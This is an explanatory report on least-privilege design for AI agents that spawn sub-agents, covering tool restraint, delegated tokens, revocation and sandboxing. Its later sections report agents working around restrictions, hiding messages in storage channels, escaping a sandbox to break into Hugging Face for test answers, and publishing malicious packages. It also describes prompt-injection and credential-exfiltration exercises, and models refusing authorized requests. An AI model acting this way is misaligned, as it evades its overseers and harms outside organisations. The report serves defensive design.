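With both the instruction and the labels, seven of the eight models finished a larger share of scenarios without a powerful tool, but for five models that share stayed below a third under every combination. Claude Sonnet 4.6's share was low because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, often adding that it had deliberately avoided the powerful tools. The scoring counts this as unfinished work, but many operators would prefer it to an unnecessary override.

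In the control, adding response times, which are unrelated to privilege, raised DeepSeek V3.2's early use of powerful tools from 18.6% to 30.7%. An engineer who edits a tool's description for some other reason could therefore change how cautious the agent is without noticing. In a smaller test on two models, labels kept most of their effect when 30% of their values were replaced by random numbers. This helps operators who label tools imperfectly, but it also suggests that an agent will follow a false label, so neither the parent agent nor an untrusted supplier of tools should write the labels.

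Knowing who authorized a request also helps models, but it makes them too cautious. *SudoBench* (2026) pairs an authorized request with an unauthorized one. When nothing distinguished the two, ten models carried out both in 55.2% of pairs. When labels showed where each instruction came from, the models correctly handled 91.2% of unauthorized requests on one family of injection tests, but only 58.0% of authorized ones.

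### Training for restraint

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which is a different skill from limiting its own privileges. Yang and colleagues applied one such method, AgentAlign, to two small models. Ministral-8B's score for harmful behaviour fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its early use of powerful tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. Qwen2.5-7B also became much less harmful, but its early use of powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. A request to enrol a student is harmless, so training a model to refuse harmful requests does not discourage it from using a powerful tool for that task.

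Yang and colleagues then trained models specifically to limit privilege. The models first imitated 1,994 examples of careful tool use, and then practised in a simulation that rewarded each attempt:

- 1 if the agent finished with ordinary tools alone
- 0.3 if it didn't, but tried every ordinary tool before any powerful one
- −1 if it used a powerful tool earlier than that
- 0.1 in other cases

Smaller adjustments in training discouraged long answers. The training reduced Qwen3-8B's early use of powerful tools from 64.9% to 27.0%, a larger and more robust reduction than a prompt instruction achieved. The three models trained this way kept at least 95.8% of their scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and tool use.

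The improvement may be smaller outside the simulation. In both training and the test, every ordinary tool failed once and then worked, so a model could do well by learning to call each one twice, which would not help when a real service stays down, as some do. The reward also gives partial credit for trying each ordinary tool once and then using a powerful one, the same delay that Parkinson and colleagues observed with labels. The 27.0% figure excludes such cases, so the trained model probably used powerful tools more often than that.

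Tu and Tu trained a model with 4 billion parameters on command-line and other tool tasks that software actually executes. *Least-Privilege Post-Training for Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that the model's rate of excess-authority errors fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. Parkinson and colleagues note that Tu and Tu also found that a least-privilege instruction helps more after training than before it, so an operator who can train the model still has reason to write the instruction.

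### When a restriction blocks the task

In Yang and colleagues' scenarios, an ordinary tool always works eventually. In practice, an agent with a minimal tool grant will sometimes find that nothing it is allowed to do completes the task, and the safe response is to stop and report this. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude did not do so. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction, which Anthropic calls persistence. Some of the cases involved real websites, including sites run by US government agencies.

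Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but it switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations while it checked its safeguards. It thinks some of the failures might not have happened if the tasks had stated the target, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. But users write ambiguous tasks every day, so it also relies on training and on separate classifiers. The report collects examples and doesn't establish how often Claude behaves this way. Still, the cases arose during ordinary work such as searching the web and filling in forms, so an agent can treat a limit as an obstacle even without hostile instructions.

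This matters for the invoice checker because an agent with a smaller grant can be blocked more often. The role's instructions should allow an incomplete report when a missing order record stops the comparison, and should explain how to request access. These instructions make it easier for the agent to stop, but the harness still has to block the workaround.

### How much enforcement restraint can replace

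A harness can treat the parent's draft as a further limit, giving the child only tools that the draft requests, the ceiling allows and the task appears to need. The draft can then shrink the grant, but even a careless or compromised draft can't expand it beyond the other two limits. Models also leave out things the child needs, so the child will sometimes have to ask for more.

A model's restraint is most useful among the tools it has been granted, because a gate that only checks permission lets every authorized call through. If the order database accepts both single lookups and bulk exports, and the checker is authorized to use both, only its own choice keeps it from exporting everything to answer one question. An instruction and accurate labels take little effort to add and make the better choice more likely. Even with both, GPT-5.2 used a powerful tool in 2.4% of scenarios, or about 13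 of the 544. An operator could accept that rate for a tool that reads too many records, but not for one that can empty an account, so the harness should withhold that tool.

The harness could also retry temporary failures itself, so that fewer errors would reach the model. Tool errors are the most common trigger for using a powerful tool. Qwen3-8B used one in 8.1% of scenarios with no errors, compared with 70.4% when each ordinary tool failed once. Neither study tested automatic retries, and they suit only calls that are safe to repeat, since retrying a payment could send the money twice.

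A gate is still needed because the studies of tool choice didn't test whether models stay restrained under prompt injection. Restraint can reduce how many calls a gate has to refuse and how many requests a person has to review, but the operator should set privilege limits on the assumption that the model will sometimes use everything they allow.

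## Keeping a child agent's authority within its parent's

A model that uses everything its grant allows may also use its right to create more agents. Suppose the invoice checker can't make payments but can spawn helpers, which can spawn helpers of their own. The operator needs to know whether any of these agents could ever obtain the payment tool. The rules for passing on authority determine whether there is a reliable way to find out.

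### Why no algorithm settles the general case

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied this question for access-control systems in general. They describe a system as a table with a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. A command checks that certain rights are present, then changes the table by adding or deleting rights, or by creating or destroying subjects and objects. For example, one command might let a file's owner give another program the right to read the file.

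A right leaks when a command puts it in a cell that didn't already contain it. The starting table is safe for that right if no sequence of commands can cause a leak. Many leaks are intentional, as when an owner shares a file. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing from the table any subjects that the owner trusts not to pass the right on before checking for safety.

No algorithm can decide safety for every access-control system. The proof builds a system that behaves like a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that moves along a tape, reading and rewriting one symbol at a time. Each subject represents one cell of the tape, and a right that the subject holds over itself represents the symbol in the cell. Another right marks the machine's position and state. Each move of the machine is a command that deletes some rights and adds others. When the machine runs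 past the end of the tape, the command creates a new subject to be the next cell. One particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, so an algorithm that could detect every leak could also decide whether any given Turing machine will reach its final state, which no algorithm can do.

The proof relies on creating subjects, which serve as an unlimited tape. Without creation, an algorithm can decide safety, but it probably needs time that grows exponentially with the size of the table. Capping the number of agents therefore makes safety decidable, but not easy to decide. Harrison and colleagues also found an algorithm for systems in which each command performs only one operation. Spawning an agent takes at least two, because it creates a subject and gives it rights. Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* later corrected an error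 in the analysis of how hard the one-operation case is.

None of this prevents someone from proving that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues ended by asking which natural restrictions would make the question solvable, and attenuation is one that suits spawning. Let *G*(*x*) be the set of rights in agent *x*'s grant. Suppose that an agent gets rights only from its parent, that the parent can pass on only rights it holds, and that nobody adds any later. Then for any chain of agents from the invoice checker *a*₀ down to a descendant *a*ₙ,

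*G*(*a*ₙ) ⊆ *G*(*a*ₙ₋₁) ⊆ … ⊆ *G*(*a*₀).

If the checker's grant doesn't include payments, no descendant's grant does either, so the operator only has to read the checker's grant to rule out payments for all of them. The Turing machine construction fails under this rule because rewriting a cell gives an existing subject a right it didn't have.

The argument covers only the rights agents hold. A descendant without the payment tool may still write a report that persuades the accounts assistant to pay someone.

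### A rule for delegated tokens

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, apply attenuation to capability tokens. In their system, AgentCap, a policy engine issues signed tokens for tool calls, and an agent can delegate a token to another agent in the same session. Let a token permit action *a* on resource *r*, with a budget of *b* calls, an expiry time *e* and a remaining depth *d*, which limits how many more times agents can pass the authority on. A delegated token, marked with primes, is valid only if

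*a*′ = *a*, *r*′ = *r*, *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e* and *d*′ < *d*.

In the accounts office, a chain of three delegations might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Holder | Permitted action | Calls | Expires | Remaining depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accounts assistant | Read March invoices | 300 | 17:00 | 3 |
| Invoice checker | Read March invoices | 120 | 15:00 | 2 |
| Table reader | Read March invoices | 40 | 14:30 | 1 |
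| Currency reader | Read March invoices | 10 | 14:10 | 0 |

The currency reader can't delegate its token because its depth is zero, and a child's depth must be lower than its parent's. The table reader couldn't have given it 50 calls or an expiry of 14:45, because those exceed the table reader's own limits, even though the assistant at the top has 300 calls and an expiry of 17:00. No agent in this chain can turn the right to read invoices into a right to pay them.

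When an agent uses a delegated token, AgentCap's gateway follows the chain back to the token that the policy engine issued. It checks that each token has a valid signature, stays within its parent's authority and hasn't been revoked. If an operator revokes the checker's token at 14:05, the table reader and currency reader therefore lose their authority at their next call. Checking a three-level chain took a median of about 0.15 milliseconds, which is negligible beside a call to a language model. In tests, AgentCap also rejected all nine attempts to expand delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. These attempts were prepared in advance, so they show that the code follows the rule but don't establish how well it would withstand an attacker who adapts.

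The rule is stricter than necessary about resources and too loose about budgets. Because the resource must stay the same, the checker can't give the table reader access to just one of March's invoices. That would require a separate token from the policy engine. The budget condition compares only one child with one parent, so the assistant could give 300 calls to each of three children, 900 in total, and every delegation would satisfy the formula. Preventing this requires a shared count, which the delegation rule doesn't include.

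Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao build partly on macaroons, a type of credential that Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add a condition before passing it on, such as an earlier expiry time or a limit to a single file, without asking the issuer. The cryptography prevents later holders from removing the condition. A macaroon could narrow the table reader's access to one invoice, if the service checking it can interpret the condition.

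AgentCap's delegation rules are also written in terms of agent types, for example allowing a supervisor to delegate to a worker. A role that a model has just invented has no type of its own, so an operator would need to define a general type for such roles.

### How L3M lends authority

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon that applies attenuation to whole agents. L3M is a harness written in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. It keeps all its agents' state in Git, a version-control system for code. A shared ledger records each agent, its parent and the contents of each grant.

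To create a child, the parent requests a specific grant for it. The harness checks the request against the parent's own grant in the ledger and refuses any request that exceeds that grant in any respect. It never trims the request to fit, because the child might then start with instructions that assume tools it doesn't have. A refusal also shows the operator that the parent asked for too much.

The right to spawn is part of an agent's grant and has three levels. At the first, the agent cannot create children. At the second, it can create only children that retire when the call that started them returns. At the third, it can create children that persist. An agent can issue grants to its children but never to itself. A human issues the first grant in each tree, and no agent can rewrite it.

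When an agent starts, L3M creates a capability token for each kind of authority in the agent's grant, such as access to certain directories or websites. Every operation that uses that authority requires the token as an argument. L3M gives the model only the tools that the agent's tokens cover, and checks each call against the token's limits again before the call reaches the operating system.

In L3M, a parent lends each child part of its own budget, measured in model calls. This avoids the problem of the 900 calls. Suppose the accounts assistant has 300 calls and lends 120 to the invoice checker and 80 to another child. It has 100 left, so the harness refuses a further loan of 150. When a child retires, its loan returns to the parent.

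### Programs that agents write for themselves

Agents can also extend L3M by writing new tools. An agent that keeps opening files to look for unfinished work can write a short Lean program that searches all of them, and the program becomes a tool the next time the agent starts. L3M restricts the program to the tokens the agent that wrote it already holds, whereas in most harnesses, code written by a model runs with whatever authority the surrounding process has.

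Before it accepts a program, the harness makes three checks:

1. The file must have a restricted form and use only approved building blocks. It can't contain code that creates tokens or reaches the operating system directly.
2. The program must declare the kinds of access it uses. If it fetches a web page without declaring network access, it fails Lean's type check.
3. The declared access must be of a kind that L3M allows programs to have, and the agent's tokens must cover it.

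A program can create child agents, but it has to use the same spawn check as the agent that wrote it. Writing a program can therefore improve an agent's work without giving it new permissions. In a test on 37 command-line tasks, with three attempts at each and no shell, Claude Opus 5 solved 27.0% with these programs and 24.3% without them, a difference of about one task. Eisenach and colleagues hadn't tuned the instructions to encourage the use of programs.

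One suggested program would suit an agent that has to act on untrusted text. It gives a web page to a new child agent whose grant includes no project files or network access, and asks it one question about the page. The program then converts the reply to "yes", "no" or "unclear", with anything unexpected counted as "unclear". If the page hijacks the child, the attacker gains almost nothing, and the agent that will act receives only one of those three words. Each call therefore passes on at most log₂ 3 bits (about 1.6), if its timing and failures reveal nothing more. The accounts assistant could use the same method to check whether an invoice matches its order. A malicious invoice could still cause a false "yes", but the assistant wouldn't receive any new instructions from it.

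### What L3M's theorems prove

Lean has checked proofs of several of these properties, and the theorems concern the code that L3M runs. Their limits are also unusually explicit.

| Property | What the theorems prove | What they leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grants | A child's grant at spawn is within its parent's, and no agent grants to itself | Later grants from a human |
| The whole tree | A descendant's grant is within the root's, once each ancestor's own branches and mail rights are added | Whether it is within the grant of every ancestor in between |
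| Budgets | One batch of loans can't exceed the parent's limit | Later loans, returns and updates |
| Self-written programs | An accepted program directly names only approved building blocks | The whole loading process and the trusted code it relies on |

The addition in the second row is needed because the simple chain of subsets doesn't hold in L3M. Each agent gets its own Git branches, which its stored grant doesn't list, and it can share them with a child. The child then holds rights that the root's stored grant doesn't contain. Any system in which agents create files has a similar problem, because a grant can't list files that don't exist yet when it is written. The bound has to allow authority over these new objects without adding authority over existing ones.

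Grants made after a child has started weaken the bound in a more important way, because the harness compares each one with the authority of whoever issues it, which may be the grandparent. Suppose the invoice checker can read invoices but not orders, and it creates a table reader. The accounts assistant could later give the table reader direct access to orders. The table reader would still be within the assistant's authority but would exceed the checker's. An operator who wants to know what the checker's descendants might eventually do must therefore look at the assistant's grant as well. If a human issues the new grant, the theorem gives no bound.

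For budgets, let *p* be the parent before a batch of loans, *p*′ the parent afterwards and *c*ᵢ the children. The theorem states that

Σ limit(*c*ᵢ) + available(*p*′) ≤ limit(*p*).

In the earlier example, 120 + 80 + 100 = 300. The theorem doesn't cover what happens when the checker retires, so it wouldn't rule out a bug that returned calls the checker had already used.

Eisenach and colleagues argue that the separate checks combine into a secure system, but they haven't proved it. Their argument also relies on Linux, Git and the Lean compiler, among other things. The system's "wild" permission includes an unsandboxed shell. An agent with that permission could edit its own grant or the ledger with a single command, and only L3M's review of risky calls could stop it. A role created at runtime should therefore never receive that permission.

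### Children that outlive their parent

Limiting what a child can do doesn't ensure that it stops when it should. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), describes orphaned agents, which keep running unseen after someone terminates the supervisor that created them. If the invoice checker crashes, only the main agent can stop the checker's helpers under the termination rule from Cai and colleagues, and the main agent may have no record of them.

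Reid and colleagues recommend that shutting down a supervisor should also shut down every agent beneath it. L3M does this when it retires an agent, starting with the deepest descendants. But a crashed supervisor may be unable to send the shutdown signal, so Reid and colleagues also recommend limits on how long each agent can live, how many can run and what resources they can use. AgentCap's shrinking expiry times offer similar protection. If the accounts assistant crashes at 13:30, the currency reader's token still expires at 14:10, although its process may keep running without that authority.

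Stopping an agent's process and cancelling its token may not stop the effects of actions it has already taken. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which an agent places a message in a queue and reserves a resource with an outside provider. The controller then cancels the work and revokes the agent's token, and the agent's process ends. But a worker on another machine may still pick up the message and use the reservation. In the accounts office, a payment might go out an hour after the agent that requested it had stopped.

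*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) sets out a fuller procedure for revocation, and a more realistic one, because it doesn't assume that a shutdown takes effect everywhere at once. After a revocation, the system marks all descendants invalid, stops new work, cancels or contains actions in progress and reports any agents it can't reach. It also revokes outside credentials where the provider allows this, and records which actions finished first. If all this takes longer than a declared limit, a person has to handle it as an incident.

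Shared agents complicate the procedure because the hierarchy is no longer a tree. Suppose the accounts assistant and a purchasing assistant both use the same currency reader. Terminating the accounts assistant's subtree would also stop valid work for purchasing. Leaving the reader running could let it continue the accounts assistant's work under the purchasing assistant's authority. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* therefore requires the system to move the reader explicitly to authority that doesn't depend on the retired assistant, in a single step that either succeeds completely or has no effect.

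*VERA* (2026) addresses the same problem by revoking individual links between agents. An agent stays active as long as some other path still authorizes it. When several links are revoked at once, their effect must be calculated jointly. The currency reader stays active if it loses only the accounts assistant's link or only the purchasing assistant's link, so a system that calculated the two revocations separately and combined the results would leave the reader running after it had lost both.

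### Authority acquired along the way

The subset argument depends on all authority passing from parent to child, but agents can also obtain authority from outside. An agent with permission to open accounts or rent computers may receive a password, a running server or another agent. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) argues that permission to acquire something shouldn't automatically include permission to use it.

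In one example, an agent's task allows it to spend twenty dollars on one isolated computer with read-only access. The agent places a valid order, pays the right amount and receives a delivery receipt, but the computer comes with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks. A check on the payment can't detect this, because an order for the intended computer could produce the same payment record.

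Limits on spending fail in other ways too. An agent whose policy allows only one free worker could use four aliases to sign up for four, at no cost. It could also get a refund for a service while the service's credential still works, which would restore its budget without removing the authority it bought.

Zhu and Wang divide an acquisition into six steps:

1. The agent proposes the acquisition, and the system authorizes the attempt.
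2. The system reserves the money or other resources it will use.
3. A broker outside the agent sends the request to the provider.
4. The broker puts whatever comes back in quarantine, where the agent can't use it.
5. Software reads the provider's own records to work out what the new resource can do.
6. A separate decision activates the resource if the agent's authority would still be within policy.

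The last decision takes into account everything acquired under the same controller, so splitting an order among aliases or obtaining a second grant doesn't reset the limits. It can also prohibit combinations, such as letting one agent both read sensitive data and publish it. A resource stays inactive if evidence about it is missing. The broker keeps the real credential and gives the agent only a reference to it. Each later use goes through the broker, which checks that the permission is still current.

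The reference design accepted all 20 safe test sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a further test that connected the design to Docker, which runs software in isolated containers, the two safe cases finished and none of the 16 unsafe ones started an unauthorized container. Zhu and Wang specified the cases and their calls in advance, so the tests support the design's logic more than its resistance to a model that tries to bypass it.

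The design also works only if every acquisition passes through the broker and every provider supplies trustworthy records. If the invoice checker can reach an ordinary website and create an account there, the broker may have no record of it. Zhu and Wang acknowledge the 1976 result and don't claim to decide safety for arbitrary acquisitions. They restrict their proofs to registered resource types whose powers software can determine. For a new role on trial, it is simpler to withhold any right to open accounts or buy services.

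### When a child needs a right its parent shouldn't hold

Under strict attenuation, a parent must hold every right that its descendants will use, so authority accumulates at the top of the tree. The accounts assistant reads strangers' email, which makes it a poor choice to hold the payment tool, but it can't create a payment agent unless it holds that tool itself.

L3M's own example has the same difficulty. Eisenach and colleagues recommend splitting research on a private project between two agents, one that can read the source code but has no network access and another that can search the web but can't read the code. They show both as children of one agent. That parent must hold both kinds of access, the combination the split was meant to avoid.

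A person can solve this by granting the right directly. In L3M, a person could set up the payment agent as the root of its own tree and let the accounts assistant send it messages. The assistant would never hold the payment tool. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* similarly lets a child exceed its parent's grant if the child has independent authority. Direct grants work well for a permanent role such as payments, which a person can set up once, but badly for roles that exist for an hour, because somebody has to be available each time.

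A broker outside the tree can grant such rights without a person approving each one. AgentCap's policy engine does part of this by letting an agent request a token directly instead of relying on its parent. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* describes a broader version from the internet company Cloudflare. People write a template for each type of task, and the system limits it to what both the requester and the agent service may do. The agent's authority can only narrow during a task, so work that needs more has to start as a newly authorized task in a fresh isolated environment. A payment agent could then receive its authority through an approved template from the manager who asked for the payment, without the assistant holding it.

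Either solution can fail if the parent controls what the more powerful agent does. Reid and colleagues warn that an agent that lacks a permission may configure and launch another agent to act on its behalf. If the payment agent pays whatever amount the assistant writes in a message, the assistant effectively has the payment tool. The payment agent should accept only an order number and an amount, and should itself check both against the order database. It also needs its own spending limit, because a hijacked assistant could still submit valid orders at the wrong time.

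A broker also brings back part of the problem that attenuation solved, because an agent's parent is no longer the only source of its rights. Sandhu (1988) found a less restrictive way to keep the analysis manageable in *The Schematic Protection Model*. Every agent would have a fixed type, and an administrator would decide in advance which types can create which others. A type may create more agents of its own type, but longer loops aren't allowed. If assistants can create payment agents, for example, payment agents can't create assistants, either directly or through other agents. With some further limits on the rights that creation introduces, an algorithm can efficiently decide whether a right could reach the wrong agent. The accounts assistant could still write new roles at runtime, but the harness would have to assign each one to an existing type.

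## The sandbox in which a new role is tried

Rules about grants and delegation limit the invoice checker's rights, but not everything its code can touch. The code uses files, memory and perhaps a network connection, and a forgotten setting in any of these can expose something that no grant covers. The harness therefore runs a new role in a sandbox during its trial, when nobody yet knows how the role behaves.

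### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on confidential data without letting the program pass the data to its owner. A program that does its job badly leaves wrong results as evidence, but one that leaks usually leaves no sign. Lampson sorted the possible leaks by the channel they use:

| Channel | Lampson's example | Equivalent for the invoice checker |
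| --- | --- | --- |
| Storage that another program can read | A temporary file that the owner opens before the program deletes it | A note in a folder it shares with other agents |
| Legitimate outputs | The bill for the service, whose amount can encode data | The list of discrepancies |
| Covert channels, which nobody intended to carry information | The program's effect on the computer's speed | The timing of its database lookups |

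Storage channels can be hard to find. Some systems prevent two programs from opening the same file at once. A program with read-only permission can then signal a 1 by holding a file open and a 0 by closing it, while its partner tests whether the file is available. With three such files, the two can exchange a steady stream of bits.

AI agents have already found their own storage channels. In May 2026, agents in separate training runs at OpenAI began leaving each other notes on an internal server that supplied software packages. After the company rebuilt the server in July, agents wrote their messages in folder names.

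Lampson's simplest remedy, total isolation, forbids a confined program to call any other program. This is impractical because even a routine request to the operating system counts as a call. A weaker rule requires every program that a confined program calls to be either trusted or confined too, so any helper that the invoice checker spawns has to run in a sandbox as well. A confined program also must not keep any memory between calls. A harness can ensure this by starting each role in a fresh environment and deleting the environment afterwards.

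For outputs, Lampson proposed masking, in which the caller determines what goes into the channel. For example, the customer could calculate the bill from a published price list. The accounts office could similarly fix the format of the checker's report and the time of its release.

If masking is impractical, the caller can instead limit how much could leak. A report that marks each of 200 invoices as matching or not matching can carry at most 200 bits, equivalent to 25 characters of ordinary text. If the checker can also choose among *k* distinguishable delays before each of *n* lookups, the timing can carry another *n* log₂ *k* bits, or 300 bits for 300 lookups with two possible delays. The total of 500 bits is far too small to leak the supplier database but enough to leak a password, which is one reason to keep passwords out of the checker's reach.

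A company rarely needs to close every covert channel for a role like this one. Closing them can slow the whole system, and to use one, an attacker would need an accomplice who could observe the database's load. An attacker could send data out much more easily through an open network connection.

### What the sandbox has to limit

| Limit | Setting for the invoice checker | What it prevents |
| --- | --- | --- |
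| Files | The March invoices, read-only, and an empty working folder | Reading the payroll or altering an invoice |
| Processes | Only those it starts itself | Stopping a monitor or another agent |
| Network | The order-lookup service and nothing else | Sending data to a stranger |
| Credentials | None inside the sandbox | Theft of a login that works elsewhere |
| Computing resources | One hour, with fixed shares of memory, disk and processor | Slowing or crashing systems that others use |

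An agent can get around these limits with a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another location. If the harness checks a path before following the link, the agent can use a link inside a permitted folder to reach files outside it. Anthropic therefore recommends following links first and checking the real location. Resource limits are easy to overlook when a role has nothing secret to steal, but sustained agent activity made OpenAI's package server unavailable on 4 July 2026.

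### Isolation methods

Isolation methods differ mainly in how much the agent's code shares with the host, the computer it runs on. The most important shared component is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls files, memory and hardware for every program.

With process limits, the agent's code runs as an ordinary program under extra rules that the host's kernel enforces. The code makes its requests directly to that kernel, so a flaw in the kernel may let the code escape the sandbox. gVisor puts a second, smaller kernel, which itself runs as a program, between the code and the host's kernel. It handles most of the code's requests, so far fewer reach the host's kernel. A virtual machine has a complete kernel of its own and shares only the hardware and the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical computer into virtual ones. Lightweight virtual machines, such as Amazon's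 Firecracker, keep the separate kernel but start faster because they simulate much less hardware.

Anthropic uses all three approaches and compares their startup costs in words:

| Method | What the agent's code shares with the host | Anthropic product | Startup cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Process limits | The kernel, under extra rules | Claude Code | Low |
| gVisor | The kernel, behind a second layer | Running code in claude.ai | Starting a container |
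| Virtual machine | The hypervisor and hardware | Claude Cowork | Booting a full machine |

Startup time matters less the longer a role runs. A ten-second start would add 0.3% to an hour of invoice checking but would double a ten-second job. A harness that spawns many short-lived agents could start its virtual machines in advance, but it shouldn't pass a used machine to the next role, because the second agent could read whatever the first left behind.

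A stronger isolation method doesn't make up for careless settings. A virtual machine with access to an employee's entire home folder protects that employee's files less than a process sandbox limited to one folder of invoices.

### How Anthropic contains its products

Anthropic chose each product's isolation based partly on whether its users could judge what the agent was about to do. In claude.ai, code runs on Anthropic's servers, and the files disappear after each session. The agent can't access the user's computer, so the isolation mainly protects Anthropic's systems and keeps customers' sessions apart.

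Claude Code runs on the user's computer, usually a programmer's. Its first version let the agent read files freely and asked the user to approve everything else, but within weeks users were approving requests with little attention. Anthropic then added a process sandbox using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The agent can read files and write inside its workspace, but network access is blocked by default. The sandbox cut approval requests by 84%.

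Cowork is for office workers, whom Anthropic doesn't expect to understand shell commands. It therefore uses a virtual machine containing only the folders the user has selected, a boundary that doesn't rely on the user's judgment. A role created at runtime resembles this case, since often nobody is watching it.

At first the whole agent ran inside Cowork's virtual machine, so a failure at startup made the product unusable. Anthropic then moved the loop that calls the model outside the virtual machine and kept code execution inside. The agent can now explain the error when the virtual machine crashes, and the virtual machine still limits which files and networks the agent's code can reach. A harness for spawned roles could use the same division, as long as the part outside the virtual machine accepts only well-defined requests from the agent.

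Isolation also hides the agent from security teams. Companies found that the monitoring software on their computers couldn't inspect Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators export event logs afterwards, though it acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring. A trial is meant to collect evidence, so the harness should log each tool call outside the sandbox, where the agent can't edit the log.

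### Credentials and permitted routes

Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host's password store. The virtual machine receives a single-session token with narrower rights, which an administrator can revoke without affecting the user's login. Because the user's credentials never enter the sandbox, the agent can't leak them through a mistake, an injected instruction or the model's own search for a shortcut.

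In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work. One step was to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The model's defences check for instructions that conflict with what the user wants, but here the user had supplied the instructions. Only blocking the outgoing request or access to the credentials file would have helped.

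The invoice checker is in the same position if a hostile email has influenced the accounts assistant, because the checker cannot independently find out what the manager asked for.

Another failure involved a network rule that worked as its designers intended. Cowork lets the virtual machine contact a short list of approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which the product needs. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could get Claude to upload other files to that service under an attacker's account. The filter checked only the destination. If *A* is the set of approved addresses, its rule for a request *q* was

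allow(*q*) ⇔ dest(*q*) ∈ *A*.

For requests to its own service, Anthropic added a condition on whose account they use:

allow(*q*) ⇔ dest(*q*) ∈ *A* and token(*q*) = *s*,

where *s* is the token issued to that session. The new check also blocks requests that would make the server fetch data from elsewhere.

Anthropic concluded that approving an address grants access to every function available there. The invoice checker's order service may also accept file uploads or send notifications, so the egress rule should name both the server and the lookup operation. Anthropic built the filter that failed, whereas gVisor and the hypervisors worked. The company therefore advises caution about custom components, although any harness that creates roles will need some of them.

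The order of startup steps can also defeat a sandbox. Claude Code used to read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder, and those settings could contain commands that ran immediately. Anthropic has since changed it to read them only after the user agrees. A harness should likewise set up the sandbox before loading a new role's files.

### Controls outside the agent's reach

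Microsoft reached a similar view with Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs problems in companies' cloud systems. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), by two Microsoft engineers, assumes that the agent will eventually do something wrong, perhaps because of a malicious line in a log. The engineers think that if a control sits inside an environment the agent can influence, a single tool call could bypass it. After a year of running the product, they had moved control out of the model and into the software around it.

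Two of Anthropic's designs differ on the same test. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox can run a particular command without protection, and a persuasive injection or a careless approval may cause it to do so. Cowork's original design had no component that could make such an exception.

Azure SRE Agent has a harder job than either, because it has to act on live systems to be useful. Its engineers use narrow permissions and short-lived credentials, and they still want a person to approve irreversible actions with serious consequences. They object to requiring approval for everything else, since the person would then be operating the system one click at a time. They aim to make many more actions safe enough to run without approval, and a trial must do the same before a role can do useful work alone.

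### Three causes of the 2026 incidents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each disclosed that agents had acted against real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The testers had asked the models to attack simulated targets and had switched off some of the safeguards in the public versions. An agent that checks invoices is much less likely to behave this way, but the three containment failures could happen in any sandbox.

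OpenAI (2026) reported that its models escaped a test environment that had no direct internet access, only access to an internal package server. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in that server to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the answers to their test. The server was a commercial product, so avoiding custom components wouldn't have prevented this. OpenAI had made the server part of the sandbox's boundary by letting agents use it, even though the intended use was harmless.

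People also missed an early warning. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced it to the evaluation, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. The Hugging Face intrusion followed in July.

OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, with independent network controls around the sandbox and the whole computing cluster. High-risk work can't have internet access, even indirectly, and must get any web content it needs from a cached service. OpenAI is also isolating or replacing shared services, and building tools to stop whole groups of evaluations quickly. Its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning action. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

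Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs that found six runs, across three incidents, in which Claude gained unauthorized access to real organisations' systems. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside evaluation company had left the connection open from the start. In the incident that later worried Anthropic most, Claude published a malicious package on the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it.

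Anthropic first described the incidents as more an operational failure than an alignment failure. It revised this view in September, after finding a fourth incident that brought the total to seven runs. It concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. The revised view gives sandbox designers less reason to expect that a model will notice an open connection and stop.

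Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that now blocks attempts to probe or escape the test environment before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also moved high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation. Evaluation partners must by default block all connections except those to the model, keep the model's access keys outside the sandbox and verify this configuration before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, and confirm that each task has a legitimate solution.

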